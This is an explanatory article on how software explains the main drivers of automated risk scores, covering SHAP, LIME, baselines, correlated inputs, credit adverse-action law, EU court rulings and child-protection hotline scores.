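# Showing the main drivers of an automated score: what reviewers should see, and whether it helps them

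## What it means for a data point to weigh heavily in a score

A risk score or priority score is a number, or a band such as "high", that software assigns to a person, a payment or a case to predict an outcome or set a priority. Banks score loan applicants and card payments, hospitals score patients, and child-protection agencies score hotline reports. In many of these settings, a reviewer such as a caseworker, fraud analyst or clinician sees the score and decides what to do. Organisations that buy or build such software have to choose what else to show the reviewer, and in particular whether to name the data points that contributed most to the score.

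An organisation keeps records, for example a dated entry for each report about a family. The software takes inputs from those records, such as the number of earlier reports, and a model turns them into a score. The model is a formula that developers have usually fitted to past cases. The reviewer then follows the score or overrides it by deciding against it. Researchers call it over-reliance when a reviewer follows a wrong score.

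Some screens show only the score. Others also list the main drivers, the few inputs that pushed that particular score furthest up or down. A screen can also let the reviewer open the underlying records, so that "five earlier reports" expands into five entries with dates and sources. Some software shows no score. A workflow-allocation tool, for example, moves the case up a queue or to a colleague, and the reviewer sees only where it ended up. Designers can combine these options. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three combinations on fraud analysts: the payment data alone, the data with a score, and the data with a score and its drivers.

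They also argue that each kind of user needs a different kind of explanation, and the needs of the reviewer and the person scored differ most. The reviewer has to judge whether the score fits the case and check whether the inputs are right, often in a few minutes and with access to the organisation's files. The person scored may never see the score, but needs enough information to contest the decision and correct a mistaken record. Lenders send reason codes to refused applicants for this purpose. A list of main drivers could help with either task, but the term "main driver" is less precise than it seems.

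### Weight, contribution and baseline

Take an invented score for cases that reach a child-protection agency:

score = 4 × warning flag + 1 × people on the case + 0.8 × earlier reports

The flag is 1 if someone has raised it and 0 if not. A case with no flag, six people and five earlier reports scores 0 + 6 + 4 = 10. Which input weighs most heavily?

An input's weight is how strongly the model responds to it in general. The flag has the largest weight, since raising it adds 4 points, while one more person adds 1 and one more report adds 0.8. But nobody has raised the flag in this case, so a screen that listed it as the reason for a high score would send the reviewer looking for something that does not exist. Multiplying each weight by the case's own value gives 0 points for the flag, 6 for people and 4 for reports, which puts people first. This ranking is not obviously better, because if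 nearly every case involves five or six people, those 6 points do little to distinguish this one.

An input's contribution is how far it moved the score in a particular case, measured from a baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that when a model is a weighted sum of independent inputs, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value in the case and its average value. The table applies this rule to the invented case twice, once using the average case as the baseline and once using another case, which might be a typical family already under investigation.

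| Input | Weight | This case | Weight × value | Average case | Contribution against average | Other baseline | Contribution against other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning flag | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| People on the case | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 4 | +2.0 |
| Earlier reports | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | +3.2 | 4 | +0.8 |
| Score or total | | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | +3.3 | 7.2 | +2.8 |

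Against the average, earlier reports contribute the most by a wide margin, and the missing flag lowers the score a little because one case in ten has a flag and this one does not. Against the other baseline, the people input contributes the most. The model, the case and the score are the same throughout. Each set of contributions adds up exactly to the gap between 10 and the baseline's score. The "weight × value" column is also a set of contributions, measured against a baseline in which every input is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all zeros among the usual baselines, along with the population average and a sample of the training data.

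The choice of baseline therefore determines which question a contribution answers. Central to Merrick and Taly's account in *The Explanation Game* (2019) is that a contribution explains why a case scored differently from a chosen set of others, so it has no meaning until somebody has chosen the set. A caseworker deciding which of forty files to open first probably wants a comparison with the other thirty-nine, while a refused borrower wants one with people who were accepted. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each refused applicant with applicants who passed. It also warns that contributions that sum perfectly do not show that the baseline was the right one, which applies well beyond lending.

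Whether a data point raises or lowers a score also depends on the case. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a loan-default model in which income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the rest. They count this as a sign of instability, but it may not be one, since a below-average income should raise the risk and an above-average income should lower it. A screen that lists "income" without a plus or minus sign therefore leaves out whether income raised or lowered the applicant's predicted risk.

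### Shapley values and SHAP

In a weighted sum, each input has the same effect whatever the others are, but in most models now in use, an input's effect can depend on the others. Suppose a fraud score gives 10 points when a payment is both unusually large and addressed to a new recipient, and 0 points otherwise. If the payment under review meets both conditions, how many of the 10 points should be attributed to its size and how many to the recipient?

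One might take each input away in turn and see how far the score falls. It falls by 10 either way, so each input would get 10 and the two contributions would add up to 20, twice the score. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory on dividing a group's winnings among its members, avoids this. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe it as what a player adds on joining the group, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. With two inputs there are two orders:

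1. Begin at the baseline, a small payment to a known recipient, which scores 0.
2. Put in the size first. The score stays at 0. Put in the recipient and it jumps to 10. The size has earned 0 and the recipient 10.
3. Go back to the baseline and put in the recipient first. Now the recipient earns 0 and the size 10.
4. Average over the two orders. Each input gets (0 + 10) / 2 = 5.

For n inputs the same procedure gives input i the value

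φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other inputs, and v(S) is the change from the baseline score when only the inputs in S take the case's real values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the payment example, S is either empty or contains the other input, each with a share of one half, so the sum is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5.

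SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is Lundberg and Lee's application of this to predictive models. Its appeal rests on a theorem that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions add up to the gap between the score and the baseline, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to respond to it at least as strongly as before. Shapley values can take a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with each input. Six groups of inputs need 64 runs of the model per comparison case, and twelve separate inputs would need 4,096. There are faster exact methods for models built from decision trees. For other models, the software usually samples the sets, in a version called KernelSHAP, so its results vary slightly from run to run.

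The theorem doesn't settle what value a model should receive in place of an "absent" input, and Merrick and Taly show how much this choice can affect the result. They imagine a removals firm whose model recommends an applicant only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In the firm's data, nine applicants in ten are men and half are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, the rule treats the two facts alike, as the fraud score treated size and recipient. KernelSHAP fills in absent values from the firm's data and gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, because most of the comparison group is male. Another Shapley method, which fills in absent values evenly from all the possibilities, gives 0.375 to each.

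Their second model is more troubling. It recommends every man and ignores lifting. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, because it uses correlations to fill in missing values and every good lifter in the data is a man. To a reviewer checking that firm for sex discrimination, the model would appear to rely on lifting as much as on sex. KernelSHAP correctly gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting.

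Some critics object to using Shapley values at all. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models for which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above one that matters to the prediction. These models show that the theorem does not rule out such errors, but not how often they happen in practice. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing the mathematics creates new complications, including a need for causal reasoning, which SHAP's users had mostly hoped to avoid.

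### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a year older than SHAP and produces its list of drivers differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate thousands of altered copies of the case and run each through the model. They then fit a simple weighted sum to the results, using only a handful of inputs and counting copies that resemble the original more heavily than distant ones. The sum's coefficients are the explanation. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Because the copies are random, a second run can produce a somewhat different list. The coefficients may also not be contributions. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, fitted LIME to the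 raw input values, where a coefficient measures how steeply the model's output rises with the input, which is closer to a weight. Run this way on the invented child-protection score, LIME would return much the same three numbers for every case, which are the formula's own weights rescaled by how much each input varies.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose a screen lists "months since last visit" first, with a contribution of 3.0, followed by "reports in the past year" and "reports in the past three years" with 2.0 each. The two report counts describe nearly the same thing, and together they contribute 4.0. They rank below the visit because the developers gave the model two versions of one fact, and a screen with room for a single driver would not show them at all.

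Naudot and colleagues work through a fraud model with this problem. Three of its inputs describe a suspicious login: a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. One remedy is to treat them as a single input and report the total. Another, the Owen value, divides the credit first among groups of inputs and then within each group, so the reviewer can still see the separate signals. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) also recommends scoring such groups directly, because splitting importance among near-duplicates can hide the signal.

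There is also a reason not to rank the members of a group at all. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of all the inputs can be both faithful to the model and stable when developers retrain it. Their short proof, which the proof-checking software Lean has verified, starts from the fact that retraining can produce equally good models that put two correlated inputs in opposite orders. A complete ranking that is faithful to each model therefore has to change with the model. On a public dataset of breast tumours, perimeter and area, which had a correlation of 0.98, changed places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, about as often as expected by chance. Correlation alone was not enough to cause this, since another pair, correlated at 0.82 but clearly unequal in importance, changed places in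 only 2%.

The theorem is about importance averaged over many cases, so it does not strictly cover a list of drivers for one case. But the same mechanism applies. If a model happened to rely on one twin after training, the reviewer's screen will list that twin as a driver. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging over 25 or more trained models, or reporting the group's total and stating that the order inside the group is arbitrary.

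Group totals also hide detail. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that a large contribution from the "revolving credit" group does not distinguish a high balance from a low limit. A borrower would respond differently to each, and a reviewer would look in different places to check them. Listing the group's members, unranked, beneath the total seems the least bad option.

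### How often the lists disagree

An organisation that wants to show main drivers has to pick an attribution method, and different methods often give different lists for the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 had often met it. The interviewees said two lists disagreed when the top inputs differed, when the same inputs appeared in a different order, or when an input raised the score in one list and lowered it in the other. They were not bothered by differences in the raw numbers, which almost all regarded as incomparable between methods.

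The team then ran six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on models trained on four public datasets. On a neural network trained with data from COMPAS, an American tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings that ran in opposite directions for multiple defendants. The methods' top-five lists were more alike in which inputs they included than in how they ordered them. The order matched far less for a classifier of news articles, where most pairs of methods placed fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.

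Part of this disagreement comes from the difference between weight and contribution. Four of the six methods use gradients, the slope of the model's output as an input changes. Two of those report something close to the slope itself, while the other two multiply the slope by the input's value or add it up along a path from a baseline. The methods within each pair agreed strongly with each other but disagreed strongly with those in the other pair. The pairs were measuring different things, and neither was malfunctioning. The practitioners did not have this explanation. In a follow-up survey, 86% of responses about how to resolve a disagreement either named an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or were from people who admitted they didn't know.

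Comparisons of SHAP and LIME from 2026 suggest that the two methods agree much more on which inputs are the main drivers than on their order. In Pratama and Tseng's loan model, the methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the correlation between the orderings was weak enough to have arisen by chance. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports closer agreement in computer security. The methods gave the same top three inputs in 91.4% of 500 high-risk alerts, and the exceptions were concentrated where two inputs were almost tied.

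Patel tested how grouping ages into bands, a routine step in data work, affects explanations. A frozen model predicted the incomes of 120 people from their census data, first with exact ages and then with banded ones. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of them. For between 45% and 94% of the people whose class did not change, depending on the bands, the SHAP contribution of age still changed by more than the method's random variation would explain. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next. A screen that shows "age: +0.137" therefore gives a more precise figure than the method can support, whereas one that listed age among the three main drivers would still have been correct after the banding.

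Even with the same explanation method, models that make the same prediction can differ in which inputs weigh most heavily. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used SHAP to explain different models, comparing only cases on which they made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, the two models' input rankings had a correlation below 0.5, and in 76.8% at least one of the top three inputs differed. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both a tree-based model and a linear model rated high-risk, the leading driver was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the linear model.

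The paper attributes nearly all of this to the type of model, because retraining the same tree-based model with a new random seed changed nothing. The software settings may explain why this differs from the coin-flip result for breast tumours. Thackshanaramana's main experiments used the default settings, which involve no random sampling during training. If the retraining test used them too, a new seed would have no effect. Caraker and colleagues turned sampling on in their most tightly controlled test and found that 23% of input pairs were unstable.

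Disagreement between models is also less worrying for a reviewer than disagreement between methods, because only one model produced the score on the screen. A list headed by prior convictions still correctly describes that model, even if a different model would have relied on age. The list becomes misleading when someone reads it as a description of the defendant.

### A contribution describes the model

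People often make that mistake. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the output as evidence about the world, for instance about why customers leave. They then simulated data in which they knew the true relationships, trained models on it and checked whether the explanations recovered the direction and relative strength of each effect. On average they often did, but the results varied widely between datasets, and models that predicted well could still give very inaccurate explanations. Correlation among the inputs reduced the explanations' accuracy the most. Sarpong and Commey describe a causal effect as what would happen if someone changed the input from outside, and they argue that an attribution measures this only under assumptions that researchers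 seldom state and data seldom satisfy.

In the invented case, earlier reports contributed +3.2 relative to the average. The contribution would be the same whether the family was in danger or a neighbour with a grudge had telephoned five times, because the model has access only to the number of reports. If two of the five reports concerned another family with a similar name, the software would still calculate +3.2 correctly, but from a wrong count. With the correct count of three, the contribution would be +1.6 and the score 8.4. The list of drivers cannot reveal this error. It can only show the reviewer which record is most worth opening, which helps only if the reviewer can open it.

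An explanation that shows only what the model responded to is still useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to occur almost entirely in the atheism group. Readers could see from this, without expert knowledge of religion, that the model would fail elsewhere. A caseworker who sees a postcode or a form number at the top of a list of drivers may be able to spot a similar problem.

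### Models simple enough to read

All of these difficulties come from explaining a model that nobody can read. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge at the start of their paper that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." The invented score is a simple model. It fits on one line, and a reviewer can recompute it by hand. A reviewer who finds that a report belongs to another family can subtract 0.8 and continue. Reviewers need no attribution method to explain the score, so disagreement between methods doesn't arise. Pratama and Tseng summarise the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should use only models that are interpretable by construction.

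A simple formula is not enough to show a reviewer what drove a score. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that nobody can take in a weighted sum of hundreds of inputs, even when every weight is displayed. A readable formula does not identify a main driver either, because a reviewer who can see every term still has to decide what to compare the case with, as the table showed.

The usual objection to simpler models is that they are less accurate, and the sources disagree about this. Jesus and colleagues state that simpler models generally predict much less accurately than complex ones, while Wang and colleagues write that recent interpretable models can match complex ones. In Thackshanaramana's experiments, which used untuned models on 24 datasets, the tree-based models averaged between 81.8% and 82.7% accuracy and a plain logistic regression averaged 79.2%. Whether a gain of about three points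 is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are and how many of them a reviewer who can follow the arithmetic would catch. An organisation can measure the accuracy gap before it buys anything, but it has to watch reviewers work to learn how many errors they catch.

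## Consumer credit: reasons owed to the person scored

American lenders have had to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision since the 1970s, long before any lender used a model too complex to interpret. Two federal laws impose this duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and its rules, known as Regulation B, set out how lenders must comply. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs the credit bureaus that compile people's borrowing histories and the companies that use their files. Lenders call the letter an adverse action notice. Regulators and banks have had to decide how many drivers it should list and what to compare the applicant with. Although the notice goes to the person scored, anyone designing a reviewer's screen faces the same questions.

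### When a lender owes reasons, and how many

Under ECOA, a lender must notify an applicant it refuses, unless it makes a counteroffer that the applicant accepts. It must also notify a customer when it makes an unfavourable decision about an existing account, such as cutting the credit limit, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study by the research group FinRegLab and Stanford's business school. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant, and it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

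When the lender relied, even partly, on a credit report, the FCRA also requires the notice to tell applicants that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. Since July 2011, the notice has also had to state any credit score the lender used, under a change described in the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011). It must list up to four key factors that lowered that score, or five if the number of recent enquiries about the applicant is one of them.

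One letter can therefore list both the key factors behind an applicant's credit score and the lender's reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, warns lenders in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the key factors do not count as the reasons for a refusal. A lender may have bought the score from a credit bureau and used it as one input among several. Missed payments could then be the main drivers of the score, while the lender refused the application because of the applicant's income. Any screen that uses somebody else's score as an input has the same problem.

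Notices usually give four reasons, but Regulation B sets no number. The CFPB advises only that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and it cites no research for this figure. The norm has still shaped the software. FinRegLab asked the participants in its study for four drivers because that is the usual number in notices.

The reasons must be specific. According to the text of Regulation B quoted in *reg b adverse action*, a thread on a bank compliance forum, a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must also be the ones the lender actually used. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.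 It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

### From a scorecard to a reason code

The traditional credit model is a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose a lender requires 180 points and an applicant gets 125. The CFPB names two acceptable ways for the lender to choose the reasons it gives for refusing credit. It can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored 180 or slightly more, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants.

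| Input | Applicant's points | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 15 | 38 | 23 | 44 | 29 |
| Applications in past year | 15 | 29 | 14 | 30 | 15 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 30 | 10 | 41 | 21 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 25 | 5 | 26 | 6 |
| Missed payments | 45 | 49 | 4 | 62 | 17 |
| Types of credit held | 10 | 11 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
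| Total | 125 | 182 | 57 | 217 | 92 |

When the applicant is compared with people who barely passed, the four reasons are card use, recent applications, the age of the oldest account and time at the current address. When the applicant is compared with everybody, missed payments replace time at the address. The missed payment hurt this applicant, but people who barely pass have often missed one too, so it explains little about why they passed and this applicant didn't. Both lists are correct and lawful. The shortfalls are contributions measured from two different baselines. The CFPB's text also permits any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

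Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing a declined applicant with people near the pass mark, because somebody who barely qualified shows more closely where the application fell short than somebody with an excellent record does. They apply this argument to a method that an American bank's researchers proposed in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The method allows several baselines, but the bank's worked example uses a strong profile, set at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every input.

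Software then matches each chosen factor to a phrase from the lender's list of standard phrases, called reason codes. Regulation B's sample list includes "Length of employment" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The matching is easy with six inputs, but a machine-learning model may have several hundred, and Blattner and colleagues point out that reducing these to four phrases may lose a lot of information. They also found that lenders like broad phrases partly because these reveal less about the model to competitors.

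### The withdrawn circulars and the rules that remain

The CFPB issued two circulars about models of this kind. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they owed specific reasons even when they relied on complex algorithms. In a footnote, it reminded them to validate the accuracy of any method, such as SHAP or LIME, that only approximates the model. In Circular 2023-03, it said that lenders' practice of ticking the closest phrase on the sample list of reasons would often be inadequate, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported in *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

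Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the 67 documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The agency's notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" (quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025). The withdrawal has a limited practical effect because ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary still require accurate and specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models. However, lenders no longer have an explicit federal warning about the sample list or about checking their approximations. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has published advice covering all 67 documents on how lawyers can keep using them in court (NCLC, 2025).

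The CFPB amended Regulation B through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which was published in April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. The rule removes liability for "disparate impact", which arises when a neutral-looking policy harms a protected group without any intention to discriminate. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give reasons is unchanged. But one purpose of that duty was to expose discrimination, and an applicant who learns that a neutral-looking factor caused the refusal now has a weaker federal claim. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). A lawsuit against the rule was still going ahead in August, according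 to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

Some states are moving the other way. Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), Colorado's Department of Law has adopted AI rules that cover lending, loan servicing and debt collection, and that specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review.

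### Testing the tools that pick the reasons

If a lender has to list the inputs that actually drove a refusal, someone needs to check whether the software identifies them. Blattner and colleagues ran the most thorough public test. They built four models from a national sample of credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The two simple models were a logistic regression and a small neural network. The other two, a larger neural network and a set of decision trees built with a program called XGBoost, used hundreds of inputs. The team then took 3,000 applicants to whom the XGBoost model gave more than a 10% chance of default and treated them as refused. Five technology companies supplied four drivers for each applicant, and the researchers also tested four open-source tools.

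Nobody knew the true drivers, so the team tested the lists indirectly. For each refused applicant, they looked for another person in the data with nearly the same values on the four listed inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should refuse that person too. They also changed the four inputs to more favourable values and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

| Complex models | Lookalikes approved | Refused applicants approved after improving the four inputs |
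|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest upward contributions | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Four random inputs | 33% | 2% |

The SHAP tools in the first row did well on both tests, while LIME was hardly better than chance. Improving the inputs that LIME picked should have lowered the predicted risk, but on average it raised it slightly. The gap was narrower on the logistic regression, which is already close to the kind of weighted sum that LIME fits. There, SHAP's lookalikes were approved 9% of the time and LIME's 18%, and LIME did better than SHAP when the team improved the inputs.

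A small setting, which controls how the tool ranks inputs, mattered a great deal. Two other tools also used SHAP but ranked the inputs by the size of their contributions, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. For one of these tools, the complex models approved 24% of the lookalikes. A tool with this setting can present an input that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal, and a lender that bought it could still truthfully say that the tool used SHAP.

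Tools that did well also agreed with one another more often. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four drivers, while two LIME tools shared 0.3. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 broad types, such as loan balance or mild delinquency, the better SHAP tools agreed on 2.25 of the four. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the disagreement was over near-duplicate inputs. They are probably right, but coarser labels also create agreement by themselves. Agreement between the LIME tools rose from 0.3 to 1.5 with the same 14 types, although their lists had little to do with the refusals.

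The credit bureau hid the descriptions of some inputs, so the team could not test whether reason codes would accurately convey the drivers to applicants. A lender might find the right four inputs and still send an applicant a vague letter.

### Europe: when a score is itself a decision

European rules on explaining credit scores come from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, companies that calculated scores could respond to both articles simply by saying that they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

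The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that answer in December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had turned her down. When she asked what SCHUFA held about her and how it had reached the score, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal the inputs and their weights, calling them a trade secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to agree, refuse or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The judges also saw that the opposite ruling would leave a gap in the law, because the bank would owe an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

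The ruling matters to any organisation that has someone review a score before a decision is made. Even if an employee formally makes the decision, the score still falls under Article 22 if the organisation nearly always follows it. The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", so an organisation that wants to argue that its reviewers really decide would be wise to record how often they override the score.

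The next case settled what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked for the logic behind the check, and the dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice as case C-203/22. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either to understand or challenge the result. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

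Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company that considers the information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in that particular case. Austrian law had normally ruled out access wherever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. American law avoids most of this conflict by requiring less disclosure, since four phrases without weights or directions reveal very little.

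Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it also covers decisions made by a human reviewer. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but software for detecting financial fraud does not. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

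The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. But in May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems for uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include the definition of a high-risk system, which Article 86 depends on, so borrowers probably cannot make much use of Article 86 before the later date. Until then, they can rely on the GDPR and the two rulings.

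### True reasons that may not help

The Austrian ruling's suggestion about changed data is what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. The invented applicant needs 55 more points. Suppose using less than 30% of the card limits earns 60 points instead of 15, and making no more than one application a year earns 40 instead of 15. Both changes together would bring the total to 195 and win approval. If a clean payment record earns 70 points, lower card use and an old missed payment dropping off the record would also bring the total to 195. The lender has to choose which of these changes to mention.

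In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue that both kinds of explanation depend on unstated assumptions. They argue that a change to an input may not correspond to anything a person can do, and that one action often alters several inputs at once. An applicant told to raise their income might move to a better-paid job and lose points for length of employment. The lender also cannot tell which change would be easiest for the applicant, or how it would affect the rest of their life. And because any short list leaves things out, the lender gets to choose which facts to tell the applicant.

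The FinRegLab results support them on advice. Improving the four drivers identified by even the best tools won approval for only about one refused applicant in seven. In a second task, the researchers asked companies for a realistic path to approval within a year. Most approaches suggested seven or eight changes per person for the simple models, but the average was 62 for XGBoost and 137 for the large neural network. A letter with four reasons can't serve as a plan for getting a loan from either of those complex models. One company's suggestions won approval for every applicant under both simple models, but about half of its changes for the logistic regression were bigger than people in the data normally achieve in a year.

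In a legal note on AI and adverse action notices, Knight (2024) writes that some new inputs have no intuitive connection with repaying a loan, and doubts that naming them educates anyone. Knight fears that strict rules would push lenders away from useful technology for little benefit to consumers, and favours light regulation.

Advice is only one purpose of the notice. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes notices as part of a wider system that lets people challenge decisions based on inaccurate data. A driver can serve that purpose even if the applicant can't change it or see why it matters. If the letter names missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, the applicant can order the credit report and dispute the entry. An unintuitive reason may be even more useful, because without it an applicant would never think to check, for example, whether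 the lender had recorded the age of their car correctly.

Shanklin and colleagues show a weakness in this reply. In their invented example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk on the model's internal scale, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method assigns 2 each to the short history and the card use, so a letter that gives only two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. But correcting the card-use figure alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either of the listed inputs. If the credit bureau had misreported card use, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

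Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but not in others. Suppose the model imposes a penalty if either of two inputs is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear on the list. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking open. A lender could calculate both rankings and include in the letter any input near the top of either. The list would then sometimes have more than four inputs, which the law allows.

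### What a reviewer's screen can take from credit notices

Lenders must name the inputs they actually used, even embarrassing ones. The same rule should apply to a reviewer's screen, because a strange driver may be the best clue to a faulty model or record. The FCRA also links the reasons to the credit report, so applicants can check a reason by obtaining the file behind it. Reviewers need at least the same access, preferably without having to request the file.

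Regulation B also has a useful rule for lenders that use both automated scores and employees' judgement. If the score alone caused the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage but an employee refused the loan, the reasons must come from what the employee considered. If the score was borderline and an employee refused after looking at the file, the reasons must come from both. An organisation can follow this rule only if its reviewers record their own reasons separately from the drivers on the screen. Otherwise the software's list will tend to become the official explanation for decisions reviewers made on other grounds.

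Other features of the notice would not suit a reviewer. A refusal letter lists only what counted against the applicant, while a reviewer also has to know what counted in their favour. A reason such as "length of residence" may satisfy the law, but a reviewer can't compare it with the file unless the screen shows the value the model used. Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed helps explain a refusal, but it has no obvious equivalent for a caseworker with a queue and no pass mark. Secrecy is also a weaker excuse for withholding details from a reviewer, because the reviewer works for the organisation that uses the score, although a vendor may still try to keep its formula from its own customers.

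Reviewers also read the reasons before the decision, whereas credit applicants read them afterwards, when the list can no longer influence it. Half a century of credit law has therefore not had to deal with that influence. Seeing four plausible drivers might prompt a reviewer to check the records, or might make a wrong score look well supported.

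## Child-protection hotlines: a score shown without its drivers

When someone calls a child-protection hotline, agency staff decide whether to send an investigator. Agencies in Pennsylvania and Colorado have given these staff a risk score without listing its drivers. Staff can't be misled by a plausible list they never see, but they still want to know why a score is high. Researchers who studied them at work found that they came up with their own explanations, some of them wrong. Yet in a randomised trial in Colorado, children had fewer injuries when staff could see a score of this kind, even without reasons for it.

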